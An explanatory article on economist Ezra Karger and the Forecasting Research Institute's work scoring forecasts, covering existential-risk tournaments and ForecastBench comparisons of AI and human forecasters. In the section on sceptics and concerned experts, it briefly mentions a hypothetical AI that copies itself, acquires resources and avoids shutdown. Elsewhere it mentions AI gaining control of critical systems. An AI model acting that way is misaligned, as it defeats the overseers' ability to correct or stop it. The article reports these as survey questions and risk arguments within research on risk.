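# Ezra Karger and research at the Forecasting Research Institute

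## Ezra Karger, his institute and the scoring of forecasts

Ezra Karger is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that he founded in 2022 with the psychologist Philip Tetlock and several colleagues. FRI asks groups of people to put probabilities on future events, many of them about artificial intelligence, and studies how good those probabilities are. Its best-known projects are a 2022 tournament on threats to human survival, an ongoing test of AI systems' forecasts called ForecastBench, and a repeated survey of experts about AI called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). All three involve the old problem of telling a good forecast from a bad one, which is especially hard when the answer is decades away.

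### Career

Karger earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics, statistics and economics in 2014 and a doctorate in economics in 2021, both from the University of Chicago. He joined the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago as a resident scholar in 2019 and became an economist there in 2021. The bank's *Our People* page now lists him as a senior economist, and EconPapers' *Details about Ezra Karger*, updated in November 2026, still gives the bank as his workplace.

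Most of his academic papers are not about AI. They estimate the effects of public libraries on children in the early 1900s, of criminal sentences, of school closures in the 1918 flu pandemic, and of stay-at-home orders on what people bought in 2020. He also helps produce an index of retail sales that the Chicago Fed uses in its discussions of the economy.

Karger is a successful forecaster himself. His CV lists him as a "superforecaster", a term explained below, in 2015, and records first places in a US government forecasting competition in 2018 and a public tournament in 2024. He belongs to one of the groups whose judgment he compares in his research.

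### The institute and its funders

According to *About FRI*, the Forecasting Research Institute aims to advance the science of forecasting so that people make better decisions on high-stakes issues. It convenes panels of experts and skilled forecasters, invents methods for questions that ordinary tournaments handle badly, and collects forecasts of what would happen if a government adopted a given policy. Tetlock, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, is its chief scientist, and Josh Rosenberg, another co-founder, is its chief executive. Rosenberg described the job in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. He was replying to *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, in which a successful amateur forecaster urged the effective altruism movement to spend its money elsewhere.

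Karger made the case for this work in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He pointed out that economists have surveyed professional forecasters about inflation and growth since the 1960s, whereas people who argue about human extinction in congressional hearings seldom state the probability they start from. FRI responded by publishing what experts and accurate forecasters each believed. Karger said the two groups "might both be wrong, but we can at least start from here."

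The institute's largest disclosed grants come from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy awarded it $6,305,675 over three years from December 2022 (*Forecasting Research Institute Science of Forecasting*) and $10,080,000 over three years from February 2025 (*Forecasting Research Institute*). It also awarded $1,071,000 (*AI Progress Forecasting Panel*) and $100,000 (*Forecasting Benchmark*). With three smaller awards, the total is about $17.8 million. Other donors paid for the 2022 tournament before FRI existed. Karger's CV lists $1.5 million from the Musk Foundation and $200,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, both dated 2020.

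Karger's CV, whose latest entries are from 2024, also lists him as an adviser to Open Philanthropy from 2023, with no end date or description of the role. So FRI's research director was advising its main funder in years when that funder was paying for FRI's research. FRI has also worked for the funder. Rosenberg wrote that it had completed commissioned research to inform Coefficient Giving's grants. None of this is secret or makes a particular number wrong, but it is a reason to want the data and scoring rules to be public.

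The funding became less certain when Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on March 30, 2026. Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI.

### Where superforecasters come from

In the 2010s the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence services, sponsored a series of forecasting tournaments. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered with the Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteers from outside government. A small share of the volunteers did much better than the rest, and the researchers called them superforecasters. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues told study participants that superforecasters had performed in the top 2% over multiple tournaments.

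The record is real, but it covers questions that resolve soon. Typical ones asked about Spanish bond yields during the Greek debt crisis or casualties in naval clashes in the South China Sea. Quick resolution gives forecasters feedback and lets researchers separate skill from luck. Nobody has a comparable record on what will happen by 2100, or on events that have never happened. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the Good Judgment Project had shown ordinary people forecasting as well as experts, or perhaps better, in some domains, but had not examined the quality of their explanations. He also said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

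### The Brier score

Tournaments need a rule for turning a probability and an outcome into a mark. The usual one for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. Someone who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

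The reason for squaring is that it makes honesty pay. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p. The score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She cannot change the second term on the right, which depends only on her belief. The first term is zero when p = q and grows as p moves away from q in either direction. If she believes 80% and says so, her expected score is 0.16. Reporting 100% raises it to 0.20, and reporting 50% raises it to 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" when, as here, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools explains that proper scores reward both high probabilities on the events that occurred and calibration, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

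For rare events, the scoring rule is still proper but nearly useless. If one forecaster gives a disaster a 0.4% chance, another gives it 3%, and it doesn't happen, they score 0.000016 and 0.0009, a difference of less than 0.001. Even if 3% is exactly right, the forecaster who said 0.4% gets the better score 97 times in 100. Their scores would differ clearly, by about 0.05, only if the disaster happened, and one disaster is poor evidence about a probability. Ordinary tournaments avoid such problems by asking hundreds of questions, but forecasts of human extinction can't be tested on hundreds of independent cases.

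Forecasters can't be rewarded for accuracy on a question about 2100 until 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, concluded that standard tournaments are "misaligned" with the task of forecasting existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. They proposed adding scores for how well people predict one another's judgments.

### Reciprocal scoring

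Karger and Joshua Monrad, with Mellers and Tetlock, had set out such a method the year before. It works like this:

1. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and split them into two teams that cannot communicate.
2. Every forecaster answers the same questions, with the aim of predicting the median forecast of the other team.
3. Once the forecasts are in, the organisers pay each person according to the squared distance between her forecast and the other team's median. They need not wait for the event.

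The method also suits policy questions, including some that never resolve. If forecasters predict how many people will die with a government mask order and how many without one, the difference doesn't isolate the effect of masks, because governments are more likely to order masks when deaths are already rising. A forecaster who thinks masks save lives could therefore still predict more deaths with the order. Karger and colleagues instead asked what would happen if the government imposed the policy at once, with all else equal. No one observes that world, so the forecasts can't be scored against an outcome.

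The paper uses an example to explain why predicting other people's answers could lead forecasters to think hard about the world. Three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three agree. They could therefore win without any effort by all answering 0. But if Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group always does the modelling, and that everyone who does it reaches the same answer, then 500 million is the only answer on which all three can agree. The blogger Scott Alexander made the same point in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, writing that if all forecasters expect the others to strive for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on.

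A mathematical version shows what the argument needs. Call the true answer θ. Each forecaster makes an effort e, at a cost C(e), and gets a noisy estimate of θ that sharpens as e rises. If she submits f, her payoff is

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

where f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, and π is the size of the prize for matching the others. Her best f is a weighted average of two things, her estimate of the truth and her guess at what the others will submit. If everyone's estimates are right on average, the two coincide and she reports what she believes. A bigger prize then buys more effort and sharper forecasts, even though nobody can check them against θ.

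The first experiment, in June 2021, used questions whose answers could later be checked. The researchers recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after exclusions. They asked participants to forecast ten quantities for June 30, including the oil price, the temperature in Central Park and new Covid-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned each participant to compete for accuracy prizes, to compete for the same prizes by matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, or to join a control group whose bonuses were awarded by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters also answered the questions. The table shows median errors, scaled so that the control group has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Lower numbers mean more accurate forecasts.

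| Group | People | Error of central forecast | Error of full range | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored on the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Scored on matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The two incentive groups' central forecasts did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group's. When the researchers scored the full range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, the matching group did slightly but significantly worse than the group scored on outcomes (p = 0.03). The method therefore reduced accuracy only a little in this test, but the conditions favored it. Participants predicted a panel's forecasts rather than each other's, on questions less than four weeks out, where superforecasters are good. The instructions also told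 them that accuracy was the best way to match the panel.

The second experiment was closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating US deaths from Covid-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how much 13 policies or bundles of policies would reduce them. The teams had no contact but ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. They ranked a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order highest, and expected it to save more than 40,000 lives in 2020.

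However, the method rewards agreement, which did not guarantee accuracy. The median forecast for deaths in 2020 was about 280,000, against just under 379,000 reported. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but the country had reported nearly 317,000 by the end of that September. The typical forecaster had given only a 5% chance that the year's deaths would exceed 300,000. The policy ranking could still be sound, since a forecaster can misjudge the size of an epidemic and be right about masks. Later studies supported parts of the ranking, such as the low place for a ban on gatherings of more than 50, but several found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy.

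Karger and colleagues anticipated several ways the method could fail and proposed practical remedies for most of them. Anonymous teams make collusion harder, and judges can discourage laziness by rewarding well-argued explanations. A forecaster might also leave out private information because the other team lacks it. Large teams address this by making it likely that someone on the other team finds the same information. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

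Shared bias is harder to fix. If a forecaster thinks the others will overshoot the truth by some amount b, she maximizes her expected payoff by raising her own forecast by b × π/(α + π). When the prize matters to her four times as much as the truth does, she raises it by four-fifths of the error she expects from the others. A bias that nobody notices is worse still, because everyone reports honestly, agrees and gets paid. The paper argues that forecasters with strong records have little bias to anticipate. That is reasonable for next month's oil price, but for extinction by 2100 it assumes what is in doubt, because there is no track record to support it.

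Some evidence suggests that forecasters do think this way. Of 19 participants who completed an anonymous survey after the Covid-19 tournament, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs and seven said they sometimes had not. The average gap between belief and report was 15%. Four said one reason was that they expected the other team to be biased. Seven said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong.

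## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the summer of 2021, Karger and Tetlock applied for a grant to ask experts and accurate forecasters how likely humanity was to suffer a catastrophe or go extinct. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which includes a table of his own probability estimates for nuclear war, pandemics, AI and other threats, and many people were citing it. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he found little else besides a survey people had filled in quickly at a conference and a few policy reports. He and his colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 to collect many people's forecasts on the same questions and see whether argument would bring those forecasts closer together.

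### Design

The tournament had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counted 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in a post about the tournament's later results. An earlier summary by Rose Hadshar and FRI lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but it also reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so the later count must be correct.

The organisers recruited experts by writing to people in universities, companies and think tanks who worked on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or climate change, and by asking their own contacts to spread the word. About 500 people applied, and analysts used publications and work histories to judge which applicants were experts and in what fields. The organisers took more AI experts than climate experts because they had more questions about AI. Only about ten experts were nuclear specialists. Karger calls the group a convenience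 sample and doesn't claim that it represents experts in general.

All participants forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions. A "catastrophe" meant more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and "extinction" included the population falling below 5,000.

Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next the organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. At every stage participants wrote down their reasons, which came to more than five million words.

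The organisers set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accuracy on questions that had resolved by then. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, paying participants for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Participants also gave their own unpaid forecasts for those dates, and most of the published medians come from these. To encourage persuasion, the organisers gave cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful.

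### The forecasts for 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reported the main results in July 2023. The table also includes median forecasts for particular threats, taken from Hadshar's summary and Karger's interview.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Which experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | All fields | 9% |
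| Extinction from any cause | 6% | All fields | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 30 AI experts | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 29 AI experts | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | Nuclear experts | 0.07% |
| Extinction from asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.004% | Domain experts | 0.004% |

The two groups agreed about risks such as asteroids, for which the historical record gives forecasters a starting point. Karger took this as evidence that the experts were not simply more pessimistic about everything. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (4% versus 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill nearly everyone.

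Both groups expected AI to advance quickly. The organisers defined an advanced AI system by a long list of abilities. The experts' median date for such a system was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The groups differed much more about the consequences. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labor cheaply, or something equally transformative, would arrive by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters who answered gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the experts gave 6%. Their earlier median estimates for extinction from AI were 0.225% and 2%. The questions were worded differently, so the comparison is rough, but most of the disagreement remained when both groups assumed powerful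 AI.

Hadshar and FRI summarised the teams' arguments. People who thought extinction unlikely pointed to the logistics of killing everyone, including the millions in remote places, and expected governments to keep AI away from critical systems. Others replied that people would hand over those systems because AI would run them more efficiently, and that an AI with access to biological weapons might need to succeed only once. The groups agreed more about what to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the threats, both gave AI the largest share.

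### Four months of argument

During the tournament, the AI experts' median forecast for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with 12 times at the start. Karger doesn't put much weight even on that change. News during the tournament may have changed people's minds, and dropouts make the change hard to interpret. One reader of FRI's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

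Karger and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Forecasting existential risks* that the failure to converge was their most puzzling scientific result. Selection is an obvious possible explanation for the original gap. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. Karger answered that the experts' figures were close to those in earlier surveys, and that the most worried specialists may have been too busy to join. Three superforecasters also told him they were staying away because they thought the experts were wrong. If many others felt the same, a fuller sample of superforecasters would have been even further from the experts. Selection also can't explain why the people who did take part changed their forecasts so little.

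Several participants blamed the format. One, commenting on the announcement, remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback from mostly anonymous teammates. Another doubted that comment threads suited such a complicated subject and had wanted to set up calls. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, found some of them excellent and compared others to "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand." The prizes did little to help, because they rewarded people for persuading others and paid nothing directly for improving their own forecasts for 2100.

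*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers a psychological explanation. It suggests that people look for evidence that they are right, and do so more freely when they can't be embarrassed by the outcome. As support, it reports that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. However, someone who sincerely expects AI to accelerate would produce the same pattern, and Karger has said that a flat line and an exponential curve are hard to tell apart near the start. The paper's better evidence is that the worried participants overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be, which suggests that they had misjudged the people they were arguing with.

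The participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of experts on this measure, only five people, gave a median risk of extinction from AI of 0.24%, against 3% for all the AI experts. The superforecasters did better on the measure than the experts, but only because they were better at predicting each other. They are a small community whose members have spent years comparing forecasts.

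### Sceptics and worried experts

In April and May 2023 FRI tried again with fewer people and a single subject, AI risk. Rosenberg led the project, and Karger co-authored the resulting paper, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven AI sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI worked together for eight weeks. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts, and all had taken part in the XPT. The concerned participants were domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism. Both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and wrote summaries of each other's arguments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

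| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI beats humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

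"Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the XPT's. The small change in estimates had little to do with debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said the reason was the attention AI risk had started getting from politicians and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4.

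The participants also looked for "cruxes", short-term questions whose answers would change their minds. For each, they estimated the chance of a yes and said what they would then believe about catastrophe by 2100. The researchers used these answers to calculate how much each crux could be expected to narrow the gap between opponents. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, it was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

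Such a finding would have raised the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But they thought it had only about a 1% chance of happening, so they didn't expect their estimate to change. The concerned group would have been reassured if years went by without such a finding. Most cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned group's best cruxes were about research on keeping AI under control, while the sceptics' were about whether lethal technologies appeared or an AI actually sought power. Neither group cared much about near-term economic effects.

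The 5% figure is less disappointing than it sounds. FRI points out that if a single question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. The researchers also tested the cruxes one at a time, and several surprises together might shift people's views more. Karger added that nobody has good data on how well people predict their own changes of mind.

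The project makes poor engagement a less likely explanation, since both groups could summarise the other's case well and still hardly changed their estimates. It is also some evidence against the idea that superforecasters just didn't know enough about AI, though limited because the organisers had picked sceptics with very low estimates. However, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned. Reading the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may read more of them.

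Karger thinks the disagreement comes mainly from long-term expectations and from what he calls worldviews. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and they were readier to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. There was a similar hint in the XPT, where people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics. Karger said this could reflect pessimism, or a reasonable belief that the threats are connected, for example because AI might make biological weapons easier to build. These worldviews are beliefs about how things happen, and people who disagree about them may still share the same values. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, likewise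 found that the disputes were mostly about causes and predictions rather than morals.

### Asking the public in a different way

FRI also recruited several hundred members of the public online and asked them about the same risks. Their median estimate was 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, between the superforecasters' and experts' figures. The researchers then asked the same people again, this time showing them a list of eight to ten unlikely events with their actual probabilities. (An American's chance of dying from lightning, the kind of example Karger uses, is about 1 in 300,000.) The median for extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million, and the median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million.

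The new version both asked for odds instead of percentages and gave people a set of examples, so it is hard to say which change lowered the estimates. In a later test, the researchers removed the least likely examples and found that several people chose the lowest number offered. They may have meant only that the risk was tiny. If so, the 1 in 30 million figure doesn't measure anything, though the original 2% may not either.

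Nobody had given the superforecasters or experts the same test when Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris in 2024. An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity to comments on the announcement, expected a smaller effect among them because superforecasters work with probabilities regularly and most of the experts already had opinions. The commenter who had raised the problem agreed, but said that even an effect a thousand times smaller would matter a great deal. Examples of known risks can also improve people's estimates. Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million, then changed her guess to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the lightning figure. The right answer is about 1 in 50,000.

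### The first questions to resolve

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, out of 172 by FRI's count, which seems to treat different dates as separate questions. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but not enough to beat the trend formula.

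Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Language models also scored higher than expected on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, superforecasters had given these four outcomes a 9.7% chance, and experts 24.6%.

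The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. So although the two groups tied overall, the experts did better on AI, the subject where the groups disagree most about extinction.

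The more accurate forecasters did not agree about extinction. FRI found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so accuracy on them is weak evidence of who understands a new technology. The four AI results are more relevant and give some reason to trust the experts more on how fast AI will improve. But the danger also depends on whether people can control the systems and how governments respond, and AI's performance in a mathematics contest doesn't measure either. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

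### Karger's own view

Karger had predicted something like this in 2024, when he told Rodriguez and Harris that the results would be muddled, with the experts perhaps ahead on AI. Rodriguez asked which group he trusted more on existential risk, and he declined to favor either. He said that superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but that if AI is changing quickly enough, perhaps only people at the frontier can follow it. He also rejected settling on a number in between, because both groups could be wrong in the same direction. He said the tournament had not much changed his own fairly strong beliefs about these risks.

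The tournament made Karger want to ask fewer questions in future research, give debates more structure and recruit experts from a clearly defined population. For a later study of nuclear risk, FRI planned to survey about 100 experts instead of having them debate for four months, because the tournament's debates had changed few minds and driven many people away.

Karger advised anyone using the estimates to do the calculation twice, once with each group's figure. If the conclusion is the same at 0.3% and 3%, it doesn't matter which group is right, but the user should be less confident in a conclusion that changes. His example was the economist Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of research against the chance that it helps someone cause a biological disaster. Clancy's results depend heavily on whose forecasts are used,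 and Karger liked that the paper shows this openly. He also suggested asking the two groups about particular policies, such as making AI companies liable for harm, because people whose risk estimates differ tenfold might still want the same rules.

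## ForecastBench and the accuracy of AI forecasters

ForecastBench, which FRI launched in 2024, produces evidence much faster than the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, most of whose questions are still open. Every two weeks it gives AI systems hundreds of yes-or-no questions, and it scores their answers as events unfold. Karger was one of three joint first authors on the paper that introduced it, and Open Philanthropy funded the work.

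### From question to score

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that adds questions to a bank every night. At the time, the bank held 6,435 questions from nine sources. The program writes "dataset questions" by filling a fixed template with figures from sources such as a database of conflicts and protests, US economic statistics or Wikipedia tables. It imports "market questions" from four sites where people bet on events or post forecasts: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. A language model then sorts the questions by subject and removes poor ones.

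In their October 2025 post *How well can large language models predict the future*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger gave example questions from that September's round. One dataset question asked whether, according to Wikipedia, the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the 400m individual medley world record on October 28. A market question from Manifold asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

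Each round now has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. In the original design, AI teams got the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, so that nobody could answer them all by hand. Forecasters give probabilities for up to eight dates on each dataset question, from a week to ten years ahead, and a single probability on each market question. When a date arrives, the program looks up the answer and calculates the forecast's Brier score (lower is better).

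The answers to questions about future events can't be in a model's training data, as they can be with most tests of AI. A model that "predicts" a past election may simply remember the result. Researchers can try to avoid this by "backtesting", which means using questions that resolved after the model's training data ended. But the stated end date may be wrong, later training may add newer facts, and a web search may turn up the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) therefore calls live questions the ideal test, though a slow one.

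Earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters came from backtests, which test a system on past questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that its system was indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench's original questions, which it answered more than a year after people had. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites leaks of later information as a reason to distrust such results. These leaks are hard to eliminate, and in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) used four layers of defense in a backtest and still found later information in 1.5% of the search results that got through.

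### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

At first ForecastBench compared plain Brier scores, which works when everyone answers the same questions. A model released in 2026 can't answer a question that resolved in 2024, though, and its own questions may be easier. FRI therefore adjusts for difficulty. Murphy gives the formula:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

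On the main leaderboard, a market question's difficulty is the market's own Brier score, based on its price on the day forecasts were due, so a question counts as hard if the market was badly wrong. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, provides figures for a real example. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. On those questions, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003. The average difficulty of all market questions was 0.0769, so the superforecasters' adjusted score was 0.0830 − 0.1003 + 0.0769 = 0.0596.

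Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI estimates their difficulty from everyone's results. The method, called two-way fixed effects, treats each score as the sum of three parts:

score of forecaster i on question j = aᵢ + dⱼ + error

Here aᵢ describes the forecaster and dⱼ the question. If forecasters who usually do well all do badly on a question, the method gives it a high dⱼ. The method can also compare two forecasters who share no questions, by using others who share questions with each of them. GPT-4.5, for example, answered none of the superforecasters' questions, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between the model and the superforecasters is "fully extrapolated through intermediate models."

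In FRI's simulations, according to Dominus, rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by plain Brier score. The market version assumes that a forecaster's edge over the market is the same on easy and hard questions, but Dominus found that forecasters tend to do better against the market when the market is unsure. Correcting for this barely changed the superforecasters' score.

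In March 2026 FRI began publishing the results on a new scale. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, defined it as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

Someone who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. The square root of 0.25 is 0.5, which gives an index of 50%. Perfect foresight scores 100%, and being certain of the wrong answer every time scores 0%. The index differs from the percentage of questions a forecaster gets right, since a person who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is always on the right side of 50% but has an index of only 51%.

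The post also claimed that the index, like the Brier score, gives forecasters their best expected result when they report what they believe. A reader pointed out that this was wrong, and the Forecasting Research Institute published a correction. On a single question, the index is 100% minus the size of the error, so a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect an index of 58% if she reports 70%, but 70% if she reports 100%. The institute's rankings don't change, because the index ranks forecasters in the same order as their average Brier scores do.

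ForecastBench has two main leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard tests unmodified language models, without tools or market prices, to measure progress in the models themselves. The tournament leaderboard allows web search, extra training, combinations of models and market prices, to find the best AI forecasts anyone can produce. Systems appear on it only after 50 days, because early scores are unreliable. A preliminary leaderboard shows their results sooner, but only on dataset questions.

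### The gap closes

For the first comparison, in July 2024, FRI recruited 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public to answer questions from a set of 200. Each superforecaster began alone with 20 questions, and about halfway through the nine days they could see and discuss one another's forecasts. FRI used the median forecast for each question. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, where lower is better, and the public had 0.121. The best of 17 language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. If the superforecasters and Claude had been equally good, a gap that large would have appeared less than once in 1,000 tries (p < 0.001).

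The best models had all been given the market prices. Among models without those prices, the best score was 0.136. Giving the models recent news articles did not help.

| Date | Superforecasters | Best AI system | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 0.096 | 0.122 | Brier score, same questions |
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 | Adjusted Brier score |
| March 2026 | 70.6% | 67.9% | Brier Index |
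| April 2026 | 80.3% | 75.8% | Brier Index, market questions only |
| August 2026 | 75.6% | 76.6% | Brier Index, market questions only |

By October 2025 the public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd, and GPT-4.5 led the AI systems. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues moved the projected date to May 2027.

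In February 2026 FRI published forecasts from LEAP, its repeated survey about AI, of when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among members of the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* highlighted doubts in the full report. Many respondents thought an early AI win would mean little, and one noted that if enough systems entered, one would eventually beat the score by luck. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the question because it sells superforecasters' services, but the doubts it quotes came from FRI's respondents.

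In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to turn them into a final answer. Cassi was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard.

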